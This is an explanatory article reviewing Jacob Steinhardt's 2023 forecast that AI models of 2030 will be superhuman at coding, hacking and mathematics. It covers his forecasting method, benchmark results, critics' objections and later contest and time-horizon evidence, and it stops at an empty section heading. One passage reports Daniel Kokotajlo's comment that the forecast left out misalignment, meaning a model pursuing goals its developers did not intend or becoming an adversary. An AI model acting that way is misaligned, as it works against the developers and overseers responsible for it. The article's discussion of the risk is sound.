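# Steinhardt's 2023 forecast that AI models of 2030 will be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics

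## The 2023 post and its method of forecasting

Jacob Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like?* forecasts what large AI models will be able to do in 2030. Steinhardt posted it on the blog Bounded Regret on 7 June 2023, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns to predict text from enormous amounts of it and can then answer questions and write essays or code. "GPT-2030" is Steinhardt's name for a hypothetical model with the abilities, computing resources and speed that one would project for 2030.

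The central claim is that GPT-2030 will be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics. Steinhardt thought it would potentially be superhuman at protein engineering too, because a specialised system had already beaten people there and a general model with similar training data might do the same. He also expected GPT-2030 to work at about five times human speed, to run in enough copies to do 1.8 million human years of work, to share what each copy learned with the others, and to train on unfamiliar kinds of data such as molecular structures and network traffic. He called all of this his median bet. He never settled on one group of people as the standard for "superhuman". For mathematics he compared the model with most professional mathematicians, while for coding he cited a test score that would beat all but the very best programmers.

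Steinhardt was then an assistant professor of statistics at the University of California, Berkeley. Schmidt Sciences' fellowship profile, *Jacob Steinhardt*, lists his earlier work at OpenAI and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and includes forecasting the future of machine learning among his research subjects. He has since become an associate professor and the co-founder and chief executive of the AI research lab Transluce, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*.

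### Zeroth-order and first-order forecasts

Steinhardt argued that people forecasting AI tend to take today's best system and add whatever improvements feel reasonable. He called this a zeroth-order forecast and thought it would underestimate progress in a fast-moving field. In a first-order forecast, the forecaster measures the past rate of progress, extends it, and adjusts for likely slowdowns or speedups. The names come from calculus. If $f(t)$ is a quantity at time $t$, the zeroth-order approximation is $f(t+h) \approx f(t)$, and the first-order approximation, $f(t+h) \approx f(t) + h f'(t)$, adds the change expected from the current slope.

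*Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, a chapter of notes from Steinhardt's forecasting course, illustrates the difference with Covid. In February 2020, most people assumed that the end of March would look like the middle of February. Extending the recent trend in case counts would have given a better forecast. The method depends heavily on which quantity the forecaster extends, since the trend in free intensive-care beds would have given no warning.

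Growth trends can also slow down. Early in 2020, COVID-19 cases were doubling about every four and a half days, and at that pace the whole world would have caught the virus within four months. A footnote in the notes gives an example from AI. Steinhardt had taught that the computing power used in the largest AI experiments grew about tenfold a year between 2012 and 2018. When he returned to the lecture a year later, the newest record-setting experiment had used only about twice as much computing power as the previous one. Over the seven years from 2023 to 2030, tenfold annual growth would produce a ten-million-fold increase, while annual doubling would produce a 128-fold increase.

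### The benchmarks

Machine learning researchers usually measure the rate of progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems for comparing systems. Three benchmarks matter for the forecast.

MATH consists of 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, split it into 7,500 problems for training and 5,000 for testing. A computer grades only the final answer, which must match exactly. For a rough human comparison, the researchers gave university students 20 problems to solve in an hour without a calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 right and missed the other two because of arithmetic errors. The best language model scored 6.9%.

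MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), tests breadth with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Random guessing scores 25%. Untrained online workers scored 34.5% and GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, scored 43.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, partly by educated guess.

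*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021) introduced the third benchmark, which contains 10,000 programming problems, from introductory exercises to college competition level. A program passes if it gives the right output on a set of test cases, which average about 21 per problem in the test half of the benchmark.

Steinhardt co-authored both the MATH and the MMLU papers, and the MATH paper contains a first-order forecast that failed badly. He and his co-authors plotted accuracy against model size, extended the line, and estimated that a model would need around $10^{35}$ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to reach 40%. Sixteen months later, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) presented Google's Minerva, which scored 50.3% with 540 billion parameters. A smaller version scored 43.4% with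 62 billion, more than twenty powers of ten below the estimate.

Minerva's score came mostly from further training and from the way its answers were chosen, rather than from its size. The general-purpose model it was built on, with the same 540 billion parameters, scored 8.8%. Further training on mathematical web pages and scientific papers, with solutions written out step by step, raised that to 33.6%. The rest of the gain came from having the model solve each problem 64 times and taking the most common answer, which helps because wrong attempts can give many different answers, while correct ones usually agree. The MATH paper had said that real progress would need new methods, and its trend line assumed that the methods would stay the same.

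### The contest of 2021

Steinhardt came to his own approach after watching other people get this wrong, and getting it more wrong himself. In August 2021 his research group commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. The contestants had to predict the best score on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. The first deadline gave these results:

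| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | labelling images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU fell far out in the tail of the forecasters' predictions. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, they had considered any score above 20% on MATH in 2022 extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had thought the forecasters too bold. Their prediction of 52% by 2025 had astonished him in 2021, and he doubted that his own range would have extended to 50%. Models reached that score in 2022, three years before the forecast date.

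The last row of the table shows that adversarial robustness, the ability to resist inputs deliberately altered to cause mistakes, improved more slowly than the forecasters expected. The contest is therefore evidence that people underestimated progress on two benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, one of them by a very large margin, but not that they underestimate progress in every area of AI.

Lack of effort may not fully explain the low forecasts. The prize money came to roughly $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score with no such limits, and the score of June 2022 was already near the 75th percentile of that forecast.

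But Google published Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day of the forecast's deadline. The best published score before it was 6.9%, so if the paper had come out a day later, the same forecasters would have been about six points too optimistic. Progress on MATH came in one jump, so the accuracy of a forecast for a single day depended heavily on when the jump happened. In an invited talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022), Steinhardt discussed what people should and should not conclude from the miss.

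### The forecast of July 2022, step by step

Steinhardt urged other researchers to put their predictions on record, then recorded his own in July 2022. He and his research group spent about an hour on them. The half of the forecast about MATH shows how a first-order forecast works.

Steinhardt started with the trend in the best score, which had risen from 6.9% on 5 March 2021 to 50.3% on 30 June 2022. He put this at 2.9 points a month, which on a straight line gives about 85% for June 2023. The interval is closer to 15.8 months than to 15, so the rate should have been about 2.7 points a month, which gives about 83%.

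Then he adjusted for a slowdown. On other benchmarks, large early gains had usually given way to smaller ones. MATH still seemed to have plenty of easy improvements left, so Steinhardt guessed that progress would continue at 60% of its old speed:

$$50.3 + 0.6 \times 2.9 \times 12 \approx 71$$

With the corrected rate the answer is 70, so the error in the dates changes the forecast by one point. The 60% is a judgment rather than the result of a formula, and choosing 50% or 70% instead would have moved the forecast by about three and a half points either way.

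As a check, Steinhardt ignored the trend and listed where further gains might come from. Replacing a simple vote with a better way of choosing among a model's many answers could easily add 8 points, and at most 25. Training on more mathematics might add 5, and improvements in step-by-step reasoning could add 3 to 5. The model underlying Minerva was trained on too little data for its size, and fixing that would add perhaps 4. Combining these, and assuming that some large organisation made the effort, he estimated a median gain of 21 points, which again gives 71%. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the 60% and the sizes of the gains in the same sitting.

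Steinhardt estimated the chance that a year would pass with no relevant publication. He counted six leading language-model papers since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at that rate, there is an 18% chance of a year without one. For papers aimed at mathematics, he guessed 33%. Multiplying the two gives 6%, but he settled on a 12% chance of no significant progress because a year without one kind of paper would probably also lack the other, and a new model's developers might not test it on MATH.

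Steinhardt's first median was 71%. He raised it to 73% because Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, predicted 74%. He gave a 10% chance to a score below 55% and a 10% chance to one above 90%. Hypermind's forecasters predicted 64%.

The MMLU trend was steadier, at about 1.2 points a month. The record was 67.5%, but Minerva was much better than the record-holder at the science questions, and combining the two models' strengths would already give 74.2%. Adding a year of progress at three-quarters of the old speed gave 85%, while adding only the obvious improvements gave 79%. Steinhardt's final median was 82%.

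### How the forecasts turned out

Steinhardt scored both forecasts in August 2023, two months after the GPT-2030 post. MATH had reached 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast (at the 41st percentile of his distribution), and MMLU had reached 86.4%, slightly above it (at the 66th). The Metaculus community did a little better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did worst, because their MMLU forecast was again far too low.

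The MATH result of 69.6% came from OpenAI, where Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, further trained the base version of GPT-4 on mathematical text and took a majority vote over its answers. They reached their headline figure of 78.2% by using a second model to judge each step of a solution and pick the best of many attempts. They trained that second model on human labels of solutions to 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems and measured the score on the remaining 500. The forecasting question ruled out any training on the test set, so only the 69.6% counted. The higher score would have been above Steinhardt's median instead of below it, but still well within his range.

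He also reviewed his reasoning, which is a harder test than checking the final number. Much of it held up, but he had forgotten that the next model would be trained on more data as well as being larger. He had also forgotten that a new model can be worse than the old one in some respects. The OpenAI team used 1.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text, compared with 26 billion for Minerva. He had expected better prompts to improve step-by-step reasoning, but his best explanation afterwards was that it improved because OpenAI had trained the model on its own correct solutions.

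Steinhardt estimated that that last step added 8 points, more than any other. This estimate is shaky because Lightman and colleagues wrote that they intended the step only to teach the model a format, and Steinhardt inferred its effect from a similar experiment on an easier benchmark. OpenAI had not published enough about GPT-4's training for outsiders to check it. His estimates for all the steps add up to 18 points, slightly less than the actual gain of 19.3.

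Steinhardt himself cautioned that the result rested on only two forecasts ("N=2"). A good forecaster would expect outcomes near the middle of the predicted distributions, but a mediocre one could get the same result twice. Each forecast covered one year and concerned a percentage that someone could look up at the end.

The claims about GPT-2030 are different because they reach seven years ahead and no single score settles whether a model is superhuman at hacking. The closest evidence on such forecasts is discouraging. Planned Obsolescence pointed to a survey from mid-2022 in which machine-learning experts expected to wait years for abilities such as writing a high-school history essay. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had these abilities within months. The experts underestimated progress, which is the error Steinhardt was warning about, but that is little evidence that anyone could forecast seven years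 ahead.

To forecast as far as 2030, Steinhardt relied on Metaculus predictions for harder tests and on an argument comparing what models learn from with what evolution prepared humans to do. He could not simply extend the trend on MATH, because at the old rate models would have reached 100% around the end of 2023, and a benchmark cannot measure further progress once models have solved it.

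## Why models were expected to surpass humans at some skills first

Apart from the benchmark trends, Steinhardt had a general argument for expecting models to pass humans at mathematics, programming and hacking before they caught up elsewhere. He gave it one paragraph. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. Evolution adapted humans to their surroundings, while training adapts models to enormous amounts of internet data. Humans and models therefore have different skill profiles, meaning that they are strong and weak at different tasks.
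2. Evolution prepared humans well for seeing and moving but not for mathematics, so a machine has to be very good to match people at vision and much less good to match them at mathematics.
3. By the time models recognise what happens in a video as well as people do, they will probably be superhuman at mathematics, programming and hacking.
4. There is no strong reason for a model's abilities to level off at the human mark.

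Roboticists have long known a version of this as Moravec's paradox: the things people do without thinking, such as walking and seeing, are among the hardest to build into a machine.

### Are the skill profiles really so different?

AI models are much better at some kinds of work than others. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, describes a model's skill by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended this measurement from software to other work, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. In a later note, METR (2026) put time horizons for mathematics close to those for software, but those for operating a computer through its screen 40 to 100 times lower, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. Claude Sonnet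 4.5 had a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

Those figures describe models from 2025, and operating a computer differs from recognising a video, but the order is the one Steinhardt expected. He was cautious about physical skills for the same reason, and because physical data costs more to collect. He gave only a 40% chance that a general-purpose model in 2030 could assemble a scale-replica Ferrari on its own.

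It is less clear that evolution explains the order. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where a computer can check the answer, and it has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. The lack of checkable answers gives a reason for models to lag there, but Steinhardt's argument does not, because evolution did not prepare anyone to grade philosophy.

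Checkable answers can't be the whole explanation either, because the models of 2025 were far worse at tasks on a screen than at software, even though a script can often check whether a model has completed those tasks. Steinhardt listed automatic feedback in the same post as one of the things that would make a task suitable for GPT-2030, but he didn't use it in his argument about skill profiles.

The step about video concerns the order of events and gives no date. It would still hold if models became superhuman at mathematics in 2044 and matched people at video recognition in 2045. It also depends on developers putting comparable effort and data into both skills. A model trained only on video could match people at recognising videos without being able to do mathematics.

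A commenter on LessWrong, where Steinhardt reposted the piece, objected to the claim about levelling off. A language model learns to predict what people write, including their mistakes, so a better model might become better at making human mistakes. This is a real problem for a model that learns only by imitation. But AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, had already become superhuman by playing against itself, with the rules of the game determining who won. Work in mathematics and programming can be checked in a similar way, and models have since proved theorems that human mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. The objection still partly holds for skills without such a check, and Steinhardt acknowledged that deep learning might stay below human level in some domains.

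### How much computing power and text would there be?

Steinhardt also estimated how much computing power developers would use to train a model in 2030. Besiroglu and colleagues had extrapolated from more than 500 existing models in 2022 and arrived at $4.7 \times 10^{28}$ operations (single steps of arithmetic), with a range from $5.1 \times 10^{26}$ to $3 \times 10^{30}$. The Metaculus community expected $2.3 \times 10^{27}$ at the start of 2031. Steinhardt took the geometric mean of the two central figures:

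$$\sqrt{4.7 \times 10^{28} \times 2.3 \times 10^{27}} \approx 10^{28}$$

This is about 33,000 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

A larger training run also needs more data. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, the efficient way to use more computing power is to increase model size and training data by the same factor. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so each grows with the square root of computing power. A 33,000-fold increase in computing power therefore calls for about 180 times as much data.

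Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2022 that developers would run out of high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, by 2026, but that ordinary web pages would last until at least 2030. If only high-quality text counted, training data could grow just eightfold by 2030.

Steinhardt thought developers would almost certainly find a way around this. One way is to train on synthetic data, which models generate. In his example, from Huang and colleagues (2022), a model writes 32 worked solutions to each problem and then trains on some of them. If one run of the model takes one unit of compute and the learning step that follows takes two, training on existing text takes 3 units per example. If 5 of the 32 solutions are good enough to use, each of those takes $32/5 + 2 = 8.4$ units, or 2.8 times as much. A compute budget growing by a factor of thousands can cover that increase.

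The other way is to train on new types of data. Besides video, Steinhardt mentioned genomes, at around 0.1 exabytes a day (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), and astronomical observations, which would soon reach exabytes a day. A model trained on these might understand stars and genes much better than people but still struggle with basic physical tasks.

Steinhardt used the projected figure of $10^{28}$ for computing power to estimate how many copies of a model an organisation could run. He did not derive a level of mathematical skill from it. At most, the projection supports the skill claims by making it plausible that the benchmark trends would not stop for lack of resources.

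### Tan Zhi-Xuan's objection

Tan Zhi-Xuan, then a doctoral student at MIT, replied on Twitter in June 2023. Xuan accepted that models would get faster, run in many copies and train on more kinds of data, but added, "I just don't buy the superhuman capabilities." This was because Xuan thought that transformers, the type of network behind GPT-4 and most other language models, learn shortcuts instead of general algorithms, and that more data and computing power would not change this.

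Xuan cited several papers. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang and colleagues trained different kinds of network on short strings of symbols that followed a rule, then tested them on longer strings. Transformers often failed on the longer strings, even when they only had to tell whether a given symbol appeared an even or odd number of times. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues tested language models on problems with many steps, such as long multiplication and logic puzzles. The models tended to match pieces of solutions they had seen in training instead of carrying out the procedure, and their accuracy collapsed as the problems grew. GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers only 59% of the time.

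Xuan argued that, on any finite set of examples, a large enough collection of special-case tricks gives the same answers as the true algorithm. Adding examples doesn't help if the network has room for more tricks. Developers could limit the network's size or supervise every step of its reasoning, but then they would need to know so much of the algorithm that they might as well program it themselves.

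This is a good argument about what training examples can guarantee, but a weaker one against superhuman skill. People are also bad at multiplying long numbers in their heads, so a system can outperform them without a perfect general algorithm.

Xuan also broadly agreed with Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, who thought the big jump had come between GPT-2 and GPT-3 and that recent improvements were "very modest". The MMLU scores don't support this, since GPT-4 got about twice as many questions right as GPT-3.

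Others in the thread pushed back:

- A pseudonymous user, Teortaxes, pointed out that proofs of what transformers cannot do ignore how people use them. Simple scaffolding, meaning software around the model that lets it write down intermediate steps or use tools, makes them able to do more.
- Asa Cooper Stickland noted that large language models need not be transformers, and that seven years is a decent amount of time to find something better.
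- Alyssa Vance had held a view like Xuan's for several years, but saw GPT-4 as a huge piece of evidence against it.

Xuan agreed about new architectures but thought Steinhardt should then have made clear that the forecast depended on better algorithms as well as larger models. The complaint was fair, since Minerva's jump on the MATH benchmark had also come mostly from better methods.

### Reasoning models and the dispute since 2024

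In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of steps before it answers, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to produce chains that end in correct answers.

This avoids part of Xuan's argument. The developers need a way to check the answer, which is often much easier than knowing how to find it. For example, anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors. The developers can also keep supplying harder problems, on which the tricks that worked for easy ones fail. The networks may still rely on many shortcuts, but if so, those shortcuts have been good enough for research mathematics.

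Progress also sped up. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. The best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Reasoning models may not explain all of the acceleration, because in a separate analysis Epoch AI dated it to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview.

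The clearest evidence on size comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under $10^{26}$ operations, less than a hundredth of what Steinhardt projected for 2030. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) cited a clarification that this total covers reinforcement learning as well as earlier training. A commenter there noted that the largest Claude models may have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of them. Kaplan credited algorithmic progress for most of the recent growth in capabilities, though he still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

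Kaplan also compared models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. Anthropic tested the models in different configurations, so small differences mean little, but this is unlikely to explain why GPT-4.5 scored twelve points lower despite its better loss.

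Steinhardt's projection of computing power was not necessarily far off. A steady exponential from GPT-3 in mid-2020 to $10^{28}$ operations in mid-2030 passes through about $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ in mid-2026, so most Claude models are only somewhat below that path. Xuan was right that larger networks and more text would not be enough, but the doubts about superhuman skill have proved much less accurate, at least in mathematics and programming.

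### What Steinhardt hedged

Steinhardt wrote that his "median bet" might be wrong, and was firmer only in doubting that GPT-2030 would be "GPT-4 but a bit better".

Steinhardt gave ranges for speed (0.5 to 20 times human speed) and for how much work the copies could do (400,000 to 10 million years). Each range runs from his 25th to his 75th percentile, so he saw a 50% chance that the true value would fall outside it. He thought the ranges were probably too narrow, because he had considered only the main line of development. He gave no such ranges for his claims about skills, although he attached a 50% probability to one concrete test of mathematical ability.

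Steinhardt preferred to think of GPT-2030 as a "sped-up worker" rather than a "sped-up human", since it would fail at some tasks that people find easy. Some work would also have to wait for slow or expensive experiments, however fast the model was. The models of 2023 could write only a few thousand tokens of reasoning before they got stuck.

That last problem limits autonomy, which is how long a system can work usefully before a person must correct or redirect it. Steinhardt guessed that GPT-2030 would manage several human-equivalent days, though he called this estimate very rough. At five times human speed, it would need attention every several hours. In machine learning research, he expected it to run and write up experiments while graduate students and scientists chose the direction and judged the results.

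### Readers' responses and Kokotajlo's comments

LessWrong's moderators curated the post, promoting it to the site's readers, and praised it for being concrete. Some of the follow-up assumed the models would have these skills and worked on the forecast's other numbers. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum calculated that 2,500 years of learning in a day would be about a third of what all the world's PhD students do, and that 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months would otherwise take around 40 million people. Steinhardt used GPT-2030 again in November 2023 for a set of catastrophe scenarios. His LessWrong posts from 2024 to March 2025 are about other subjects.

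Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI and later led the "AI 2027" forecast, liked the post but wrote that discussion of misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, was "conspicuously absent". Steinhardt had discussed people misusing GPT-2030, but not whether GPT-2030 might itself become an adversary.

Kokotajlo also thought that 2030 was too late. If GPT-2030 would greatly speed up AI research, then a weaker model in 2027 should already speed it up substantially, and the abilities forecast for 2030 would arrive sooner. The evidence so far favours this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with most of the speedup probably due to AI doing research. This estimate is very uncertain.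 Its interval runs from about 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Kokotajlo also expected that once a model could work reliably on its own for a day on many different tasks, it would very quickly learn to work for weeks, months, years and then indefinitely, because the skills involved would carry over. Another commenter doubted this, arguing that a human employee could also work alone for weeks but would gradually lose track of what the manager wanted, so check-ins would still be necessary.

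### Does a 27-hour time horizon mean three days of autonomy?

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026. This figure measures something different from Steinhardt's "several human-equivalent days", so his forecast did not necessarily come true about four years early, even though 27 hours is a little over three eight-hour working days.

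To find a time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to a model's results on the same tasks. If $t$ is the time a human needs, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \log t)}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are numbers chosen to fit the results. The time horizon is the $t$ at which this probability is one half, or $e^{a/b}$ with natural logarithms. It describes how hard a task the model can do, and the model usually takes much less time than the human did.

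A success rate of one half is also far from reliable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of METR's tasks are also self-contained and well specified, while much of the work in an ordinary job depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project.

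Time horizons show whether progress has taken off as Kokotajlo expected. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. By November, time horizons had reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, which is fast growth but not a leap to unlimited work. However, Kokotajlo's condition was a *reliable* day of work, which a 50% success rate doesn't meet.

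Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

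Data from inside the AI companies suggests that models can do real work autonomously for much less time than METR's trend implies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of that trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If a company left one of these models alone for three days on an ordinary research project, the results would probably be disappointing.

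## Coding and mathematics, where answers can be checked

Steinhardt had better evidence for coding and mathematics than for the other skills in his forecast, because both have large collections of problems that a computer can grade.

### The evidence for coding in 2023

Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft tested GPT-4 on 100 problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. The problems had appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the answers. GPT-4 solved 38.0% on its first attempt and 53.0% within five, while LeetCode's human users solved 38.2%. Steinhardt's statement that it outperformed a strong human baseline is therefore true only if the model gets several tries. GPT-4's first-attempt rate was double the 19.0% that OpenAI's previous model had managed.

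Models did worse on harder problems. GPT-4 was weaker on Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, although DeepMind's specialised system AlphaCode was about as good as the median competitor. On the APPS benchmark, AlphaCode scored 7.8%. Parsel, which splits a problem into small functions and has a language model write each one, scored 25.5%.

Steinhardt relied on Metaculus, whose forecasters gave 2027 as the median year for a model to reach 80% on the coding benchmark APPS. He thought such a score would beat all but the very best humans. The Metaculus question, opened in 2021, is harder than "80% on APPS" suggests, because it counts only the competition-level problems, the hardest of the benchmark's three groups, and the model gets one attempt at each.

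The question was still open in October 2025, with a median of 26 May 2027. That was seven weeks later than the median in July, even though an OpenAI system had beaten every university team at the leading student contest in between. The question can't resolve until someone publishes a qualifying score, and by then developers were demonstrating their models at live contests instead, so forecasters were probably not waiting for models to improve. Another Metaculus question, *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (RyanBeck, 2024), asked about winning a single live contest on the site, and forecasters correctly gave it a chance of only 1%.

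### Programming contests

OpenAI's systems went from an average result to first place in about two years:

| Contest | OpenAI's result | Human results |
|---|---|---|
| International Olympiad in Informatics 2024 | 49th percentile | about half scored higher |
| AtCoder heuristic final 2025 | 2nd place | one of 12 finalists scored higher |
| International Olympiad in Informatics 2025 | 6th place | five of 330 scored higher |
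| ICPC World Finals 2025 | 12 of 12 problems | best team solved 11 |
| AtCoder heuristic final 2026 | 1st place | all finalists scored lower |
| AtCoder algorithm final 2026 | 5 of 5 problems, 8,300 points | best finalist scored 4,300 |

The ICPC is a contest for university teams. OpenAI's system received the same problems as the students and had the same five hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). GPT-5 found 11 of the solutions. An experimental model chose which answers to submit and solved the last problem itself, on its ninth submission. OpenAI had not trained either model for the contest, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Google's system solved only 10 problems, but these included one that no human team solved.

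AtCoder's finals in Japan are harder still, because each has a dozen finalists who are among the world's best competitive programmers. They compete for the highest score on one open-ended problem in the heuristic final, and must find exact solutions to several mathematical problems in the algorithm final. Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho, narrowly beat OpenAI's system in the 2025 heuristic final. In 2026 the organisers chose a problem designed to help humans, but OpenAI's system won. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

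The algorithm final took the system longer than OpenAI had expected. It had usually solved all the problems from earlier contests within an hour, but it needed about three hours for one problem in the final and longer for another. No human finalist solved the one that took longest, or one of the easier three. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) adds that the system had no internet access, but software around the model let it use extra computing power during the contest. OpenAI also sponsored the event. Because of the extra computing power, the result is weak evidence of how efficiently a model can do this. But by the strictest standard, a comparison with the best people alive, it makes AI superhuman at contest programming more than three years before 2030.

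### From contests to software work

A contest problem comes with a complete description and a judge that accepts or rejects the program within seconds. Most programmers spend much of their time on other kinds of work, such as finding out what a customer wants or changing old code without breaking it.

Kinniment and colleagues came closer to real work by giving models and skilled people the same coding and optimisation tasks. The models usually matched or beat the people. But these were still tasks that METR could score, while a company cares about the software it releases.

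MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of what happens between writing code and releasing it. Developers who used AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180%. They started 50% more projects than developers without AI but made only 30% more releases. More apps reached the popular app stores, without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews.

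A simple calculation shows how a large gain in coding can become a small gain in releases. Suppose that writing code takes up a share $s$ of the time needed for a release, that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. Output then rises by 30% if

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/2.8} = 1.3$$

which gives $s \approx 0.36$. If a bit more than a third of the work is writing code, the two findings fit together without the AI's code being any worse than a person's. But 180% was the largest gain in coding activity, and more activity is not the same as faster work, so this is only an illustration.

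The AI's code may also need more correction. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted AI agents, code review, in which a colleague reads new code before it goes into the product, became the bottleneck. Reviewers took longer, asked for changes to a larger share of the code and left more comments.

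These studies measure tools that people used over several years, so they lag behind the best models of late 2026. They don't contradict the narrow claim that GPT-2030 would be superhuman at coding, but they suggest that a company can use a model that writes code faster and better than most professionals and still release only somewhat more software.

### Mathematics and the Olympiad

For mathematics, Steinhardt cited Minerva's 50% score on the MATH benchmark, which he considered better than most human competitors, and he saw several easy ways to raise it. Developers could use better data, improve the models' step-by-step reasoning and reduce arithmetic errors. They could also use autoformalisation, in which a model translates ordinary mathematics into a language that a computer can check.

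Metaculus forecasters expected AI models to score 92% on the MATH benchmark by 2025. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* reported that the reasoning model o1 scored 94.8% on the 500 MATH test problems that Lightman and colleagues had set aside a year earlier.

The forecasters' median year for an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2028. Several models performed at gold-medal level in July 2025, and Google's Deep Think tied for the best AI result, according to Epoch AI. None received any credit for the sixth and hardest problem, which was in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. *ComBench* (2026) treats such problems as a particular weakness of AI, because the solver often has to construct an unusual object, such as a colouring that meets many conditions at once.

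That weakness did not last long, at least at the Olympiad. In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence gave an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in that year's contest. In July, several systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42 (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). The Metaculus forecast for a gold medal had been about three years too late, and Steinhardt had adopted it without saying he expected faster progress.

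### Five theorems from a combinatorics journal

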